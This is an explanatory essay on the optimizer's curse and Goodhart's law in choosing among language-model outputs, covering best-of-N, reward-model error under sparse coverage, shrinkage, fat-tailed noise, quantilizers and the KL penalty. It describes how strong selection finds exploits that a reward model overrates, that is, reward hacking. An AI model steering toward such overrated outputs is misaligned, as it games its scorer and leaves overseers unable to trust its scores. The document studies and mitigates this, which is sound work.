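# The optimizer's curse as a reason to distrust rare high-scoring outputs

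## Scores, selection and what counts as a rare output

Developers of language models often generate many candidate answers to a question, score each one automatically and keep the top scorer. No automatic score is perfect, so the winner may have come first partly because its score was too high. One argument in AI safety holds that a rare output with a very high score is more likely to be a scoring mistake than a common output with the same score. If that is right, developers have reason to distrust a rare winner, and perhaps to penalise it.

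*Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the forum LessWrong about a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined, is probably the closest published statement of the idea. It describes optimising hard for a stand-in measure as, in effect, searching for places where the measure exceeds the thing it stands for. These may include places where learning the measure "worked poorly or ran into a snag". The entry does not mention rarity by name, and it concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the effect.

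An output's *true value* is how good it is by the standard people care about, which they usually cannot observe directly. Its *proxy score* is the measured stand-in they use to choose among outputs. *Proxy error* is proxy score minus true value, so it is positive when the score is too high. A *scorer* is whatever produces the proxy score, such as a test suite, a human judge, a simulation or a *reward model*, which is a neural network trained on human or other judgements to score a language model's outputs. The *base distribution* is the distribution of outputs before any selection or optimisation by score, and a *rare output* belongs to a kind that has low probability under it. The claim is that, of two outputs with equal proxy scores, the rarer one should have the larger proxy error.

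### The optimizer's curse

The argument's statistical basis is a result in decision analysis, which puts numbers on business and policy choices. In *The Optimizer’s Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) asked what happens when an analyst estimates the value of several options and the client takes the one with the highest estimate. They defined an option's "true value" as the figure that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would reach. A client might pay $50,000 for an estimate when the true value would cost millions to find.

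An analyst estimates the values of three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. The estimates have independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so each estimate is unbiased. If the client chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.85. The option's true value is still zero, so the client should expect a disappointment of 0.85. In other units, the expected disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates.

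The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but slowly. It is 1.03 with four options, 1.54 with ten, and about 3.2 with a thousand. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on selecting among language-model outputs, states that the average maximum of N standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 log N), and that the gap between the average and this bound vanishes as N grows.

The direction of the bias does not depend on the normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is no higher than B's, so W's error must be at least as large as B's. The true values alone determine which option is B, so B's error averages zero, and W's error must therefore average zero or more.

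The size of the expected disappointment depends on how far apart the options' true values are. It is largest when the true values are equal, because then only error separates the candidates. Smith and Winkler also simulated options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a fault in the simulation made the published disappointments too small. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right figures. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the client picks the truly best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations the figures are 0.21 and 92%, and at three they are 0.07 and 98%. A noisy scorer can therefore do little harm if the best outputs are far enough ahead of the rest.

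Errors that all the options share also do less harm. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for one oil field that all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others. Similarly, a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount will mislead anyone who reads the scores as forecasts, but it won't change which output scores highest.

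Accepting an option only if its score passes a threshold is a form of selection, and it produces the same kind of bias as picking the best of many, even when there is only one option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep those that measure well, gives an example with a single proposal. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount *e*, the measurement has normal noise with standard deviation *e*, and the system accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive. The error averages zero over all measurements but about 1.53*e* over the accepted ones, because the harmful change is accepted only when the upward error is larger than *e*.

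Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse makes the estimate of the outcome too optimistic but doesn't mean the decision was bad. Similarly, according to *Goodhart's Curse*, if the proxy score and true value follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, taking the highest score is still the best way to get high true value, even though the winner will be worse than its score suggests.

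The three-option example also doesn't involve rarity, since the expected overstatement is 0.85 whichever option wins. Applying the optimizer's curse to rare outputs in particular requires a further reason to think that their scores contain larger errors, or errors that are more often upward. The usual reason given is unequal noise, meaning that some outputs are scored less precisely than others.

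### Best-of-N and a rare output that wins

When a model generates the options, some are rarer than others. In *best-of-N*, a system draws N outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An output that the model produces once in fifty attempts will usually be absent from a handful of draws but present in a few hundred. A larger N therefore makes a rare output more likely to be among the candidates.

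Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, illustrates the consequences with a small example. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote it for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that raises the probability of outputs that a reward model scores highly. The same numbers apply to best-of-N. A model has three possible outputs, here called A, B and C, and "acceptability" represents true value.

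| Output | Base probability | Acceptability | Proxy score | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

The proxy score is weighted 60% on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature. C has that feature in full (1.0, against 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B), so it gets the highest score despite being the least acceptable output. The scorer would still look good to anyone who checked it on ordinary samples, because C is too rare to lower the correlation between proxy score and acceptability by much. Across the base distribution, that correlation is about 0.88.

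Best-of-N selects C whenever it appears. The chance that C appears at least once in N draws is 1 − 0.98^N, which is about 18% for ten draws and about 87% for a hundred. A single random draw has an average acceptability of 0.743. Best-of-4 raises this to about 0.84, mostly because A is selected over B whenever both appear. With more draws, C is selected more often and the average falls. Best-of-10 still averages 0.81, but from nineteen draws onwards the selected output is worse on average than a single random draw, and at a hundred draws the average is 0.47. In Gans's own setting, the limit of very aggressive training is a model that produces C every time, with an acceptability of 0.4.

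A and C fit the claim under examination because their scores are nearly equal, but A is common and better than its score, while C is rare and worse than its score. However, Gans stipulated C's acceptability of 0.4. If it were 0.95 and the score stayed the same, the 18% and 87% would be the chances of finding an excellent answer that the model hardly ever writes. The arithmetic shows that rare high scorers are more likely to turn up with more draws, but not whether they are mistakes.

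### Noise and breakdown

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures by mechanism, and two of these mechanisms matter here. In *regressional Goodhart*, the score is true value plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as in Smith and Winkler's three options. In *extremal Goodhart*, selection leads to unusual cases where the ordinary relationship between score and true value no longer holds.

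Rare outputs could suffer from either kind of error, and the remedies differ. If the problem is fresh noise in each measurement, a second independent measurement of the winner will on average give its true value. Measuring again doesn't help with output C, which would score 0.64 every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example of this persistent error. A straight-line model predicts past outcomes with arbitrarily small error, but the treatment it ranks highest lies at the very end of the range, where the actual outcome is zero. The analyst uses separate data to choose the treatment and to evaluate it, which is the standard precaution against selecting on noise. The estimate is still too high because the analyst uses the same wrong model for both steps.

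### Rarity, sparse coverage and novelty

A scorer might do worse on a rare output because its training or checking included few similar examples. This is *sparse coverage*, and it differs from *rarity*, which is how seldom the model produces an output. Both differ from *novelty*, which means that an output's content is unlike that of earlier ones. The three often occur together, but each can occur without the other two.

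A coding model that almost always sorts a list with the language's built-in function might write out heapsort once in ten thousand attempts. This output is rare, but heapsort is a textbook algorithm, and a test suite that compares the final order of the list checks it as thoroughly as any other solution, so there is no obvious reason to distrust a perfect score.

Suppose a company trains a reward model almost entirely on English answers and then uses it on a service for Welsh speakers. Nearly every output is in Welsh, so Welsh answers are common under the base distribution, and their content, such as bus times or tax forms, is ordinary. The reward model's training data included few answers like these, but a rule that looks for rare outputs would not flag them.

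An output can be new without being rare for the model or needing a new kind of check. Suppose a model finds the same proof of a theorem in nine attempts out of ten, and no mathematician has seen the argument before. The scorer is a formal proof checker, a program that verifies each step against fixed rules of inference. Developers have already tried those rules on a great many proofs with steps of the same form.

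In practice, rare outputs tend to be sparsely covered because of how developers build reward models. They commonly sample outputs from a language model, collect judgements on the samples and train on the results. An output that makes up 2% of the samples then makes up about 2% of the training data, and one that was never sampled is absent. Rarity is therefore a reasonable stand-in for sparse coverage when the scorer's data came from the same base distribution. The link weakens or disappears when the data came from elsewhere, as in the Welsh case, or when the scorer does not learn from examples.

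Experiments give some support to the idea that the amount of evidence matters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treated one reward model as the "gold" standard, trained weaker proxies on its preferences and used the proxies to select among samples. The decline in gold score as selection by the proxy got stronger was more apparent when the proxy had less training data. One explanation the paper offers is that a proxy's errors vary more sharply from one input to the next when it is trained on few examples. This is indirect evidence for the claim, since the experiment varied the total amount of data and not the coverage of particular kinds of output.

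### Why text probability is a poor measure of rarity

A language model writes a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. A simple rule could call a text rare if this probability is low.

Every long text is improbable, because a text's raw probability depends mostly on its length. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) describes generation as a walk down a branching tree and defines the *branching factor* as, roughly, the effective number of plausible choices at each step. With B choices at each of N steps, there are B^N possible texts. A very predictable model might have a branching factor of 1.2, equivalent to having two equally good options at about one step in four and only one at the rest. A 500-token answer would then have about 4 × 10³⁹ versions, and each of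 them, even the blandest, would have a probability of about one in 4 × 10³⁹. Doubling the length squares the number of versions.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the crude effect of length, but the result is still a poor measure of rarity. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) describes log-likelihood concentration, the tendency of sufficiently long texts of equal length from the same model to have similar log-probabilities, even when the texts are quite different. An odd answer and a dull one may therefore get nearly the same figure. This applies to best-of-N because every candidate is a sample from the model. Text probability is more useful for strings from outside the model, such as gibberish that an attacker has found by search, which can be far less probable per token than anything the model would write.

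For these reasons, rarity has to belong to *kinds* of output. The probability of a kind is the total probability of all the texts that fall under it. The kind "heapsort", for example, includes every program that sorts by heapsort, whatever its variable names and comments. Gans's 2% makes sense only as the probability of a kind, because no single long text has a probability anywhere near 2%. One can estimate this probability by drawing samples and counting, but the method fails for very rare kinds, where the estimate matters most. A kind with a probability of one in ten thousand will be missing from a thousand draws about nine times in ten.

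The count also depends on which model produces the samples. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model helpful and well behaved, sharply concentrates probability near the start of an answer. A way of answering that was common before tuning can become rare afterwards with no change in its quality. The count depends, too, on how outputs are grouped into kinds, which the base distribution doesn't determine. The heapsort program is rare if the kinds are algorithms, but common if they are "working sort" and "broken sort". The most useful grouping for the argument would put together outputs on which the scorer tends to make similar errors, but making it would require already knowing a good deal about where the scorer goes wrong.

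## Why a high score means less where the scorer has little evidence

The optimizer's curse is a reason to distrust rare outputs in particular only if their scores are noisier than those of other outputs. The strongest case for distrust starts with a standard statistical result about how far to believe a noisy measurement, then adds the assumptions that the noise is larger for some outputs than for others and that nobody knows how large it is.

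### Equal noise leaves the ranking alone

Suppose that the true values of a model's outputs follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a variance of T. The scorer adds an error to each one, and these errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a variance of S, whatever the output's true value. An output with a proxy score of x then has an expected true value of

x × T / (T + S)

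Across all outputs, the scores have a variance of T + S. Real differences contribute T and error contributes S, so on average a fraction T/(T + S) of a score is true value and the rest is error. If the average true value is m instead of zero, the fraction applies to the score's distance from m, and the expected true value is m + (x − m) × T/(T + S). Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage* because it moves each estimate towards the average, and further when the error is larger.

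When T and S are both 1, the fraction is a half, so an output that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. The expected value is lower than the score because outputs worth 4 are very rare in this population. Among the outputs that score 4, many more are worth about 2 and were overrated by about 2 than are worth 4 and were scored accurately. The scorer is still unbiased, in that an output worth 4 would score 4 on average, but a developer knows only the score and has to infer the value.

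The fraction also depends on how much the candidates differ. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a point the organisation theorist James March made about promotion. Each round of selection removes the least skilled candidates, so the survivors are very skilled but also very alike, and luck then accounts for most of the differences between them. This kind of selection makes T smaller. If T falls from 1 to 0.25 while S stays at 1, the fraction falls from a half to a fifth. The fraction would also fall for a language model whose answers to a question had all become about equally good.

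Shrinkage multiplies every score by the same number, so the output with the highest score still has the highest expected value and should still win. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post that its author later replaced with an updated version, uses this same example of equal and independent normal noise and points out that the winner will also be worse than the best candidate in the pool. With T and S both at 1, the winner of a million draws has an expected true value of about 3.4, compared with about 4.9 for the best candidate.

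Unlike the formula, this step works for any distribution of true values. If every score has normally distributed noise of the same size, a higher score always means a higher expected value. So if a rare output and a common output have the same score, the same noise and the same distribution of possible true values before scoring, they have the same expected value. The plain optimizer's curse is therefore a reason for developers to expect the top-scoring output to be worse than its score suggests, but not a reason to penalise outputs for being novel.

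### Unequal noise changes the ranking

The fraction to believe is smaller for outputs that the scorer measures less precisely. If we measure everything in units of the standard deviation of true value, T is 1. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for familiar outputs and 3 for rare ones, so its variances are 1 and 9. The fraction to believe is then 1/(1 + 1), or a half, for a familiar output and 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, for a rare one.

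A familiar output that scores 3 therefore has an expected value of 1.5, while a rare output that scores 6 has an expected value of only 0.6. The rare output would need a score of 15 to have the same expected value as the familiar one. Rare outputs score above 6 about once in 35 cases, but above 15 only about once in a million.

If a thousand familiar outputs and a thousand rare ones have true values spread in the same way, about 29 of the rare ones will score above 6, and most likely none of the familiar ones will. The ten highest scores will almost certainly all belong to rare outputs. After shrinkage, the best familiar output will have an expected value of about 2.3 and the best rare one only about 1.0, so the top ten by expected value will almost certainly contain no rare outputs. The rare outputs are no worse than the familiar ones in this example, but the scorer has too little evidence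 to identify the good ones, so a developer who wants the best candidates should look among the familiar outputs.

Noise tends to be larger where coverage is sparse. The simplest example is a scorer that rates each kind of output by averaging people's ratings of earlier examples. Suppose that the errors of single ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 3. A score based on nine ratings then has an error with a standard deviation of 1, as in the case above, while a score based on one rating has an error with a standard deviation of 3. In general, with n ratings, the fraction to believe is n/(n + 9). It reaches 90% at 81 ratings, and it is zero for a kind that nobody has rated, where the best guess is the average of all outputs.

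A reward model is a neural network, and unlike the scorer in the averaging example, it carries over what it learned from one kind of output to others. It may therefore score a rare answer quite accurately if the answer resembles common ones in the respects that matter. It may also carry over the wrong lesson, and then its errors need not average out to zero. We are therefore making an assumption about a particular scorer when we say that its scores get noisier where it has less training data. The assumption is natural and fits the finding that proxies trained on less data failed sooner under selection, but the averaging example doesn't prove it for neural networks.

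The comparison also assumes that rare outputs have the same average value as familiar ones. Suppose the average rare output is better by a full standard deviation, so that it beats 84% of familiar outputs. The expected value of a rare output is then 1 + 0.1 × (score − 1). A developer who picks an output without seeing the scores should pick a rare one. With ten candidates of each kind, the highest-scoring rare output still has the higher expected value on average, at about 1.5 against 1.1. Somewhere above a hundred of each, the highest-scoring familiar output becomes the better choice, and with a thousand of each its expected value is about 2.3, against 2.0 for the rare one. So in a large pool, the highest-scoring familiar output can be the better choice even when rare outputs are considerably better on average, because the rare outputs are scored less precisely.

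The assumption of equal spread matters even more. If the true values of rare outputs had a standard deviation of 3, matching their noise, T and S would both be 9 for them and the fraction would rise back to a half. A rare output scoring 6 would then have an expected value of 3, twice that of the familiar output scoring 3. Unusual outputs may well be both harder to score and more varied in worth, with more failures and more triumphs among them. The case for distrust holds only if the noise grows faster than the spread of true values.

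### Stronger search and larger errors

If outputs with noisy scores are as good on average as the others, the damage is small, because a noisy output that wins by luck is still an average output. The damage is much larger if the noisy options are also bad. Yudkowsky's example of Goodhart's curse has ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have normal noise with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

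An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about 90% of the time. The highest estimate among the good actions will be around $12, and each bad action has roughly a 37% chance of beating that by luck. The agent's choice is worth about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 if it had chosen at random.

Yudkowsky also claimed that the problem grows as the search gets wider, and it does in this example. With one action of each type, the agent chooses the bad one about 38% of the time, and the average result is about −$1.50, which is better than choosing at random. With five of each, using the estimates is worse than choosing at random, and with fifty of each, the agent is practically certain to choose a bad action. The estimates are equally accurate in all three cases, so widening the search can be enough to make a useful scorer worse than random choice.

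Liu and Tsay describe a result of the same form from a 1991 model, also by March, of firms competing for first place. Each firm's performance comes from a normal distribution, and the distributions differ in both average and variance. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its average. A weak firm that wants to come first is therefore better off taking large risks. The same effect can appear in language model outputs without any such motive. If some kinds of output have noisier scores, a large enough search will favour them.

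Yudkowsky's claim also covers systems that don't list their options and compare them. Training that adjusts a model step by step towards higher scores never evaluates most possible outputs, but each step still favours changes that the scorer overrates. He expected a more capable optimiser to find smaller flaws in the proxy too, because it covers more of the possibilities.

The bad actions in the example lose $20 on average because Yudkowsky assumed they do. If they had been worth $10 like the others, choosing one would have cost nothing, and the only harm would have been an inflated forecast. His assumption is reasonable for many tasks. Most unusual programs don't work and most unusual proofs are invalid, so a scorer with little evidence should start from a low expectation. For other tasks, such as suggesting research ideas, the common outputs might be the mediocre ones. Anyone applying the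 argument has to decide what the average unusual output is worth for the task, and depending on the answer, shrinking scores towards that average can make a large difference or very little.

Shrinkage would also solve the problem in this example. An agent that knew the two averages, the two noise levels, and that the actions within each group were equally good would ignore the estimates and take any of the first five actions. Agents seldom know these things, and Yudkowsky objects that a wide search will also find the errors in such corrections.

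### When the noise level is unknown

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which scores are noisy. Usually developers have only a single number for each output, with no indication of how precise it is. The score itself is then evidence of its precision, because very high scores are much more likely to come from a noisy measurement than from a precise one.

Keep the two noise levels of 1 and 3, and suppose that half of all outputs belong to each group, but that nobody can tell the groups apart. True values still have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Scores in the precise group then have a variance of 2, and scores in the noisy group a variance of 10. For an output with score x, the odds that it belongs to the noisy group are, by Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two normal densities at x:

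odds = √(2/10) × exp(x²/4 − x²/20) ≈ 0.447 × exp(0.2x²)

If r is the resulting probability that the output belongs to the precise group, its expected value is the average of the two shrunken estimates, weighted by their probabilities:

expected value = r × 0.5x + (1 − r) × 0.1x

At a score near zero, r is about 69%, since precise scores cluster more tightly around the average. It falls to 39% at a score of 2.5, to 8% at 4 and to 0.2% at 6. The expected value peaks at about 0.64 for scores a little above 2.5, then falls to about 0.52 near 4.5 because the drop in r outweighs the gain in score. After that it rises again, because almost every output with such a score is in the noisy group, and within that group a higher score still means a better output. The expected value doesn't return to 0.64 until the score reaches about 6.4.

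About one output in nine scores between 2.6 and 6.4, and all of these have a lower expected value than an output that scores 2.6. With ten draws, best-of-N picks one of these outputs about 62% of the time.

We can account for rarity in this calculation by changing the starting odds. If scorers tend to be imprecise about rare outputs, a developer who knows that an output is rare should think it more likely to be in the noisy group before looking at its score. The table gives the expected true value for three different starting odds.

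| Proxy score | 10% chance of being noisy | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At a score of 2.5, the expected value is more than three times as high for outputs of a kind the scorer usually handles well (left of the table) as for rare ones (right). At a score of 6, the difference has nearly disappeared. A precise measurement is so unlikely to produce a score that high that the score alone is strong evidence of noise, and learning that the output is rare adds almost nothing. This counts against the claim that a rare output with a very high score deserves special suspicion. In this model, rarity matters most for scores that are good but unremarkable, and a common output with an extreme score deserves almost as much suspicion as a rare one.

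The recovery at high scores depends on the noise level having a maximum. In the two-level model it is at most 3, so noise stops being the likely explanation once a score is high enough. It might be more realistic to assume that the noise level varies smoothly and has no maximum. Suppose it is log-normal, and its logarithm has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The typical standard deviation of the noise is then about 2, and about two-thirds of outputs have a noise level between 1 and 4.

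Expected value now peaks at about 0.57, for a score of about 2.8. It falls to about 0.44 at a score of 6 and 0.34 at a score of 10, and keeps falling towards zero, the average of all outputs. This happens because the more extreme the score, the larger the noise that best explains it, so a very extreme score carries almost no information about an output's true value. Even the peak expected value is only at about the 72nd percentile of true value. Four outputs picked at random would have about a 74% chance of including one worth more than 0.57.

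These curves depend on several modelling assumptions. The true values must be normally distributed, so that outputs worth 6 or 10 practically don't exist. If such outputs did occur occasionally, an extreme score would be more believable. The noise level must also be unknown and independent of the true value. A developer who can find out how precise a particular score is, perhaps by checking how much independently trained scorers disagree about the output, can go back to the simple formula, under which a higher score is better at any given noise level.

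### When top performers are not the best

Social scientists have found the same pattern among people and firms. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) found that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. This depends on whether skill alone could produce an extreme result or whether it takes luck.

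*Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a post on the personal blog Oikofuge, describes two simple models. Each simulated agent has a level of skill, and middling skill is much more common than very high or very low skill. In the first model, agents go through a series of trials that end in success or failure. The odds depend on both skill and the agent's earlier results, so success tends to bring more success. When past results have no influence, the number of successes is a good guide to skill. When their influence is strong, the agents with the most successes have less skill on average than agents who did moderately well, and the agents with the most failures are not the least skilled. The second model replaces this feedback with random noise in performance and gives similar results.

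This also depends on uncertainty about how much luck was involved. Very skilled agents are rare, so lucky agents of middling skill outnumber them at the top, but rarity alone can't explain the result. Very skilled outputs are just as rare in the equal-noise case above, where the highest score still indicates the highest expected value. Denrell and Liu (2021) explain in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* that the strength of feedback in their earlier model varies between settings, and the evaluator doesn't know which strength applies. An extreme result then suggests strong feedback, which makes the result a poor guide to quality. In a summary of his research, Denrell likewise treats extreme performance as a sign of strong rich-get-richer dynamics. The unknown strength of feedback corresponds to the unknown noise level in a proxy score.

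According to the later paper, the mechanism doesn't apply when evaluators know that feedback is strong throughout an industry, because they learn nothing new about that feedback from an extreme result. Liu and Tsay add a condition on how much ability varies. In the 2012 model, people differ less in ability than settings differ in the strength of their feedback, so extreme results mostly reflect the setting.

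The two-level calculation shows why that condition matters. If the true values have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, and the noise levels stay at 1 and 3, the fractions to believe become 99% and 92%, and expected value rises with every increase in score. An output can now reach a score of 20 on merit, without needing luck, so a score of 20 is no longer a sign that something went wrong with the scoring. A developer therefore can't judge a high score without some idea of how good outputs of that type ever get.

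Music chart data partly support this idea. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. A later single provides new evidence of an act's talent, which rechecking the same chart would not, but its position also depends on other factors, such as promotion.

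The evidence from earnings is weaker. According to the blog Oikofuge, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the cognitive test scores of 49,000 Swedish men at military conscription with their average wages in later life. Average scores rose with wages up to about 600,000 kronor (€60,000) a year, then stayed flat, with a slight downturn at the very top. Liu and Tsay treat this as a case where the highest earners have lower ability than people who earn less. In the passage the blog quotes, Keuschnigg and his colleagues say more cautiously that ability plays no role in differentiating wages above the threshold. A flat line would mean that a very high wage indicates no more ability than a fairly high one, which is a much weaker result than the reversal in the 2012 model. The test also doesn't measure motivation, social skills or creativity, all of which may matter for high earners.

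Denrell and Liu (2021) compared the sales of action and adventure films with viewers' ratings on the Internet Movie Database. Ratings rose with sales, fell in the middle of the range, then rose again among the best sellers. They explain the dip by noting that some films get a large budget and a wide release while others get little of either. A film with middling sales probably had those advantages and did badly with them, while a film that sold slightly less may have been a good one without them. They found no dip for dramas, which open in fewer cinemas and benefit less from this kind of feedback. The curve has the same shape as the one for two unknown noise levels, but the mechanism is a little different because a wide release raises sales as well as making them more variable.

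### Errors that persist

A higher score must mean a higher expected value when the scores meet a condition statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio. For any two levels of true value, the likelihood of a given score under the higher level, divided by its likelihood under the lower level, must never fall as the score rises. Normal noise of a known size meets this condition. Denrell and Liu (2021) point out that noise with fat tails, where extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution, violates it.

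If each error is normal but the noise level is unknown and varies from case to case, the errors taken together have fatter tails than a normal distribution. Student's t-distribution, a standard example of fat-tailed noise, arises this way when the variance of the errors follows a particular distribution.

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates repeated selection in an industry of fifty firms. Each new firm is equally likely to have high skill, worth 1, or low skill, worth 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term that it draws once, on entry, and keeps for life. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. When luck is normally distributed, the proportion of skilled firms rises over time. When luck follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has very fat tails, the proportion rises at first, then falls, and ends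 close to the initial 50%. In that case, firms that have survived a hundred periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived twenty.

The condition on likelihood ratios explains this. Under fat-tailed luck, the chance that a firm is skilled peaks at about 72% for a performance near 1.6. It drops to 55% at a performance of 10 and to about 50.5% at 100, because luck of 100 is almost as likely as luck of 99. Under normal luck with a variance of 1, a performance of only 4 makes it 97% likely that the firm is skilled. Surviving a great many rounds takes an extreme performance, which under fat-tailed luck is weaker evidence of skill than the good performance needed to survive a few.

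The effect went away when Denrell and colleagues had each firm draw new luck in every period. Selection then steadily raised the proportion of skilled firms, even with the fat-tailed distribution, because one lucky draw was not enough to pass many separate tests. If a fixed reward model overrates an output, that output will pass every round of filtering by the model because its score stays the same. Filtering with a series of scorers would be closer to drawing new luck each round, provided their errors are independent. But scorers trained on the same data may well lack evidence about the same rare outputs, so a later scorer could repeat an earlier one's mistake.

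## Rules that mark down unusual outputs

Scoring an output again with the same reward model doesn't remove a persistent error, so a developer who distrusts rare high-scoring outputs needs a different way of choosing. One option is to limit how much more likely selection can make any output than it was under the base distribution. Another is to subtract a penalty for the estimated uncertainty in each output's score. Both give up some proxy score for protection against outputs that the reward model overrates.

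### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system whose task is to make money on the stock market. A system that maximises only profit might cause a market crash. A quantilizer could start with actions that people are likely to take and choose among the most profitable.

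Suppose q is 1%. The outputs in the top 1% share all the probability, so each becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other output gets a probability of zero. In general, no output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Suppose also that an exploit, an output that scores high through a flaw in the scorer, has a base probability of one in a million. A 1% quantilizer will choose it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, however high its score. Best-of-N with enough draws would choose it nearly every time.

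The same cap limits the average harm. If harm is never negative, making each output at most 1/q times as likely multiplies the average harm by at most 1/q. With q at 10%, the average harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and with q at 1% it is at most a hundred times. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best rule under such a cap. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, explains that if no output may become more than t times as likely as it was, the way to get the highest average proxy score is to make the top outputs t times as likely and never choose the rest. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

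Because the cap applies to every individual text, it also applies to any kind of text. A developer can therefore use a quantilizer without sorting texts into kinds or calculating any text's probability. They only need to draw 10,000 outputs, rank them by score, and pick one at random from the top hundred. *Explained simply quantilizers*, another LessWrong post, suggests using a language model trained without reinforcement learning as the base distribution, but predicts that the results would be too poor in practice.

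Best-of-N also caps the chance of picking a rare output, because an output can win only if it appears, and N draws make it at most N times as likely to appear as a single draw does. Best-of-100 therefore picks the one-in-a-million exploit at most once in 10,000 attempts, the same limit as a 1% quantilizer. The quantilizer gets slightly better scores under that cap, since a random pick from the top 1% is at the 99.5th percentile on average and the best of a hundred is at about the 99th. The more important difference is that extra draws loosen the cap on best-of-N but not the quantilizer's, which depends on the q the developer set.

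A quantilizer gives no protection against exploits that are fairly common. In Gans's example, the worst output, C, has the highest score and a base probability of 2%, so a 1% quantilizer would choose it every time. With q at 10%, the quantilizer would choose C one time in five and A otherwise, for an average acceptability of 0.80. With q at 50%, the average would be 0.88, higher than best-of-N reaches with any number of draws. The best q depends on how common the exploits are, which developers usually don't know.

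The guarantee also requires that the scorer not underrate outputs by much. Suppose a scorer underrates half of all outputs by 0.2 and overrates a one-in-a-thousand exploit by 100. The average proxy error under the base distribution is then zero, so the scorer looks unbiased, but a 1% quantilizer could choose the exploit one time in ten. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if there is no limit on the errors in either direction, quantilizing has no guarantee. The only strategy with a guarantee is then to ignore the scores and imitate the base distribution.

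Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using human play as the base distribution. In each game, an agent that maximised a flawed proxy score did well on the proxy but badly on the true score, and the quantilizers did better on the true score. The strictest quantilizer was also much better than plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a car-driving game and in video pinball. Pinball was the only game of the three in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

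According to MIRI, Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a 1% quantilizer is applied separately at each of five steps, each action can become a hundred times as likely, so a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely, and a cap that large hardly restricts anything.

### The KL penalty

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback usually set a softer limit. They train the model to maximise its average proxy score minus β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the base distribution. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an output to the base model's, averaged over the trained model's outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that the penalty can prevent unstable behaviour and overfitting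 to the reward model.

The best distribution under this penalty gives each output a weight of

base probability × exp(score / β)

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. A small β lets the score dominate, and a large β keeps the model close to the base distribution.

The KL penalty counts an output's rarity against it, but a high enough score can outweigh that penalty. An output's final probability depends on its score plus β times the logarithm of its base probability, so each tenfold drop in base probability cancels out 2.3β of score. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million needs a score about 13.8β higher than that of ordinary outputs for the model to produce it as often as all of them together. If it scores higher still, the model will produce it most of the time.

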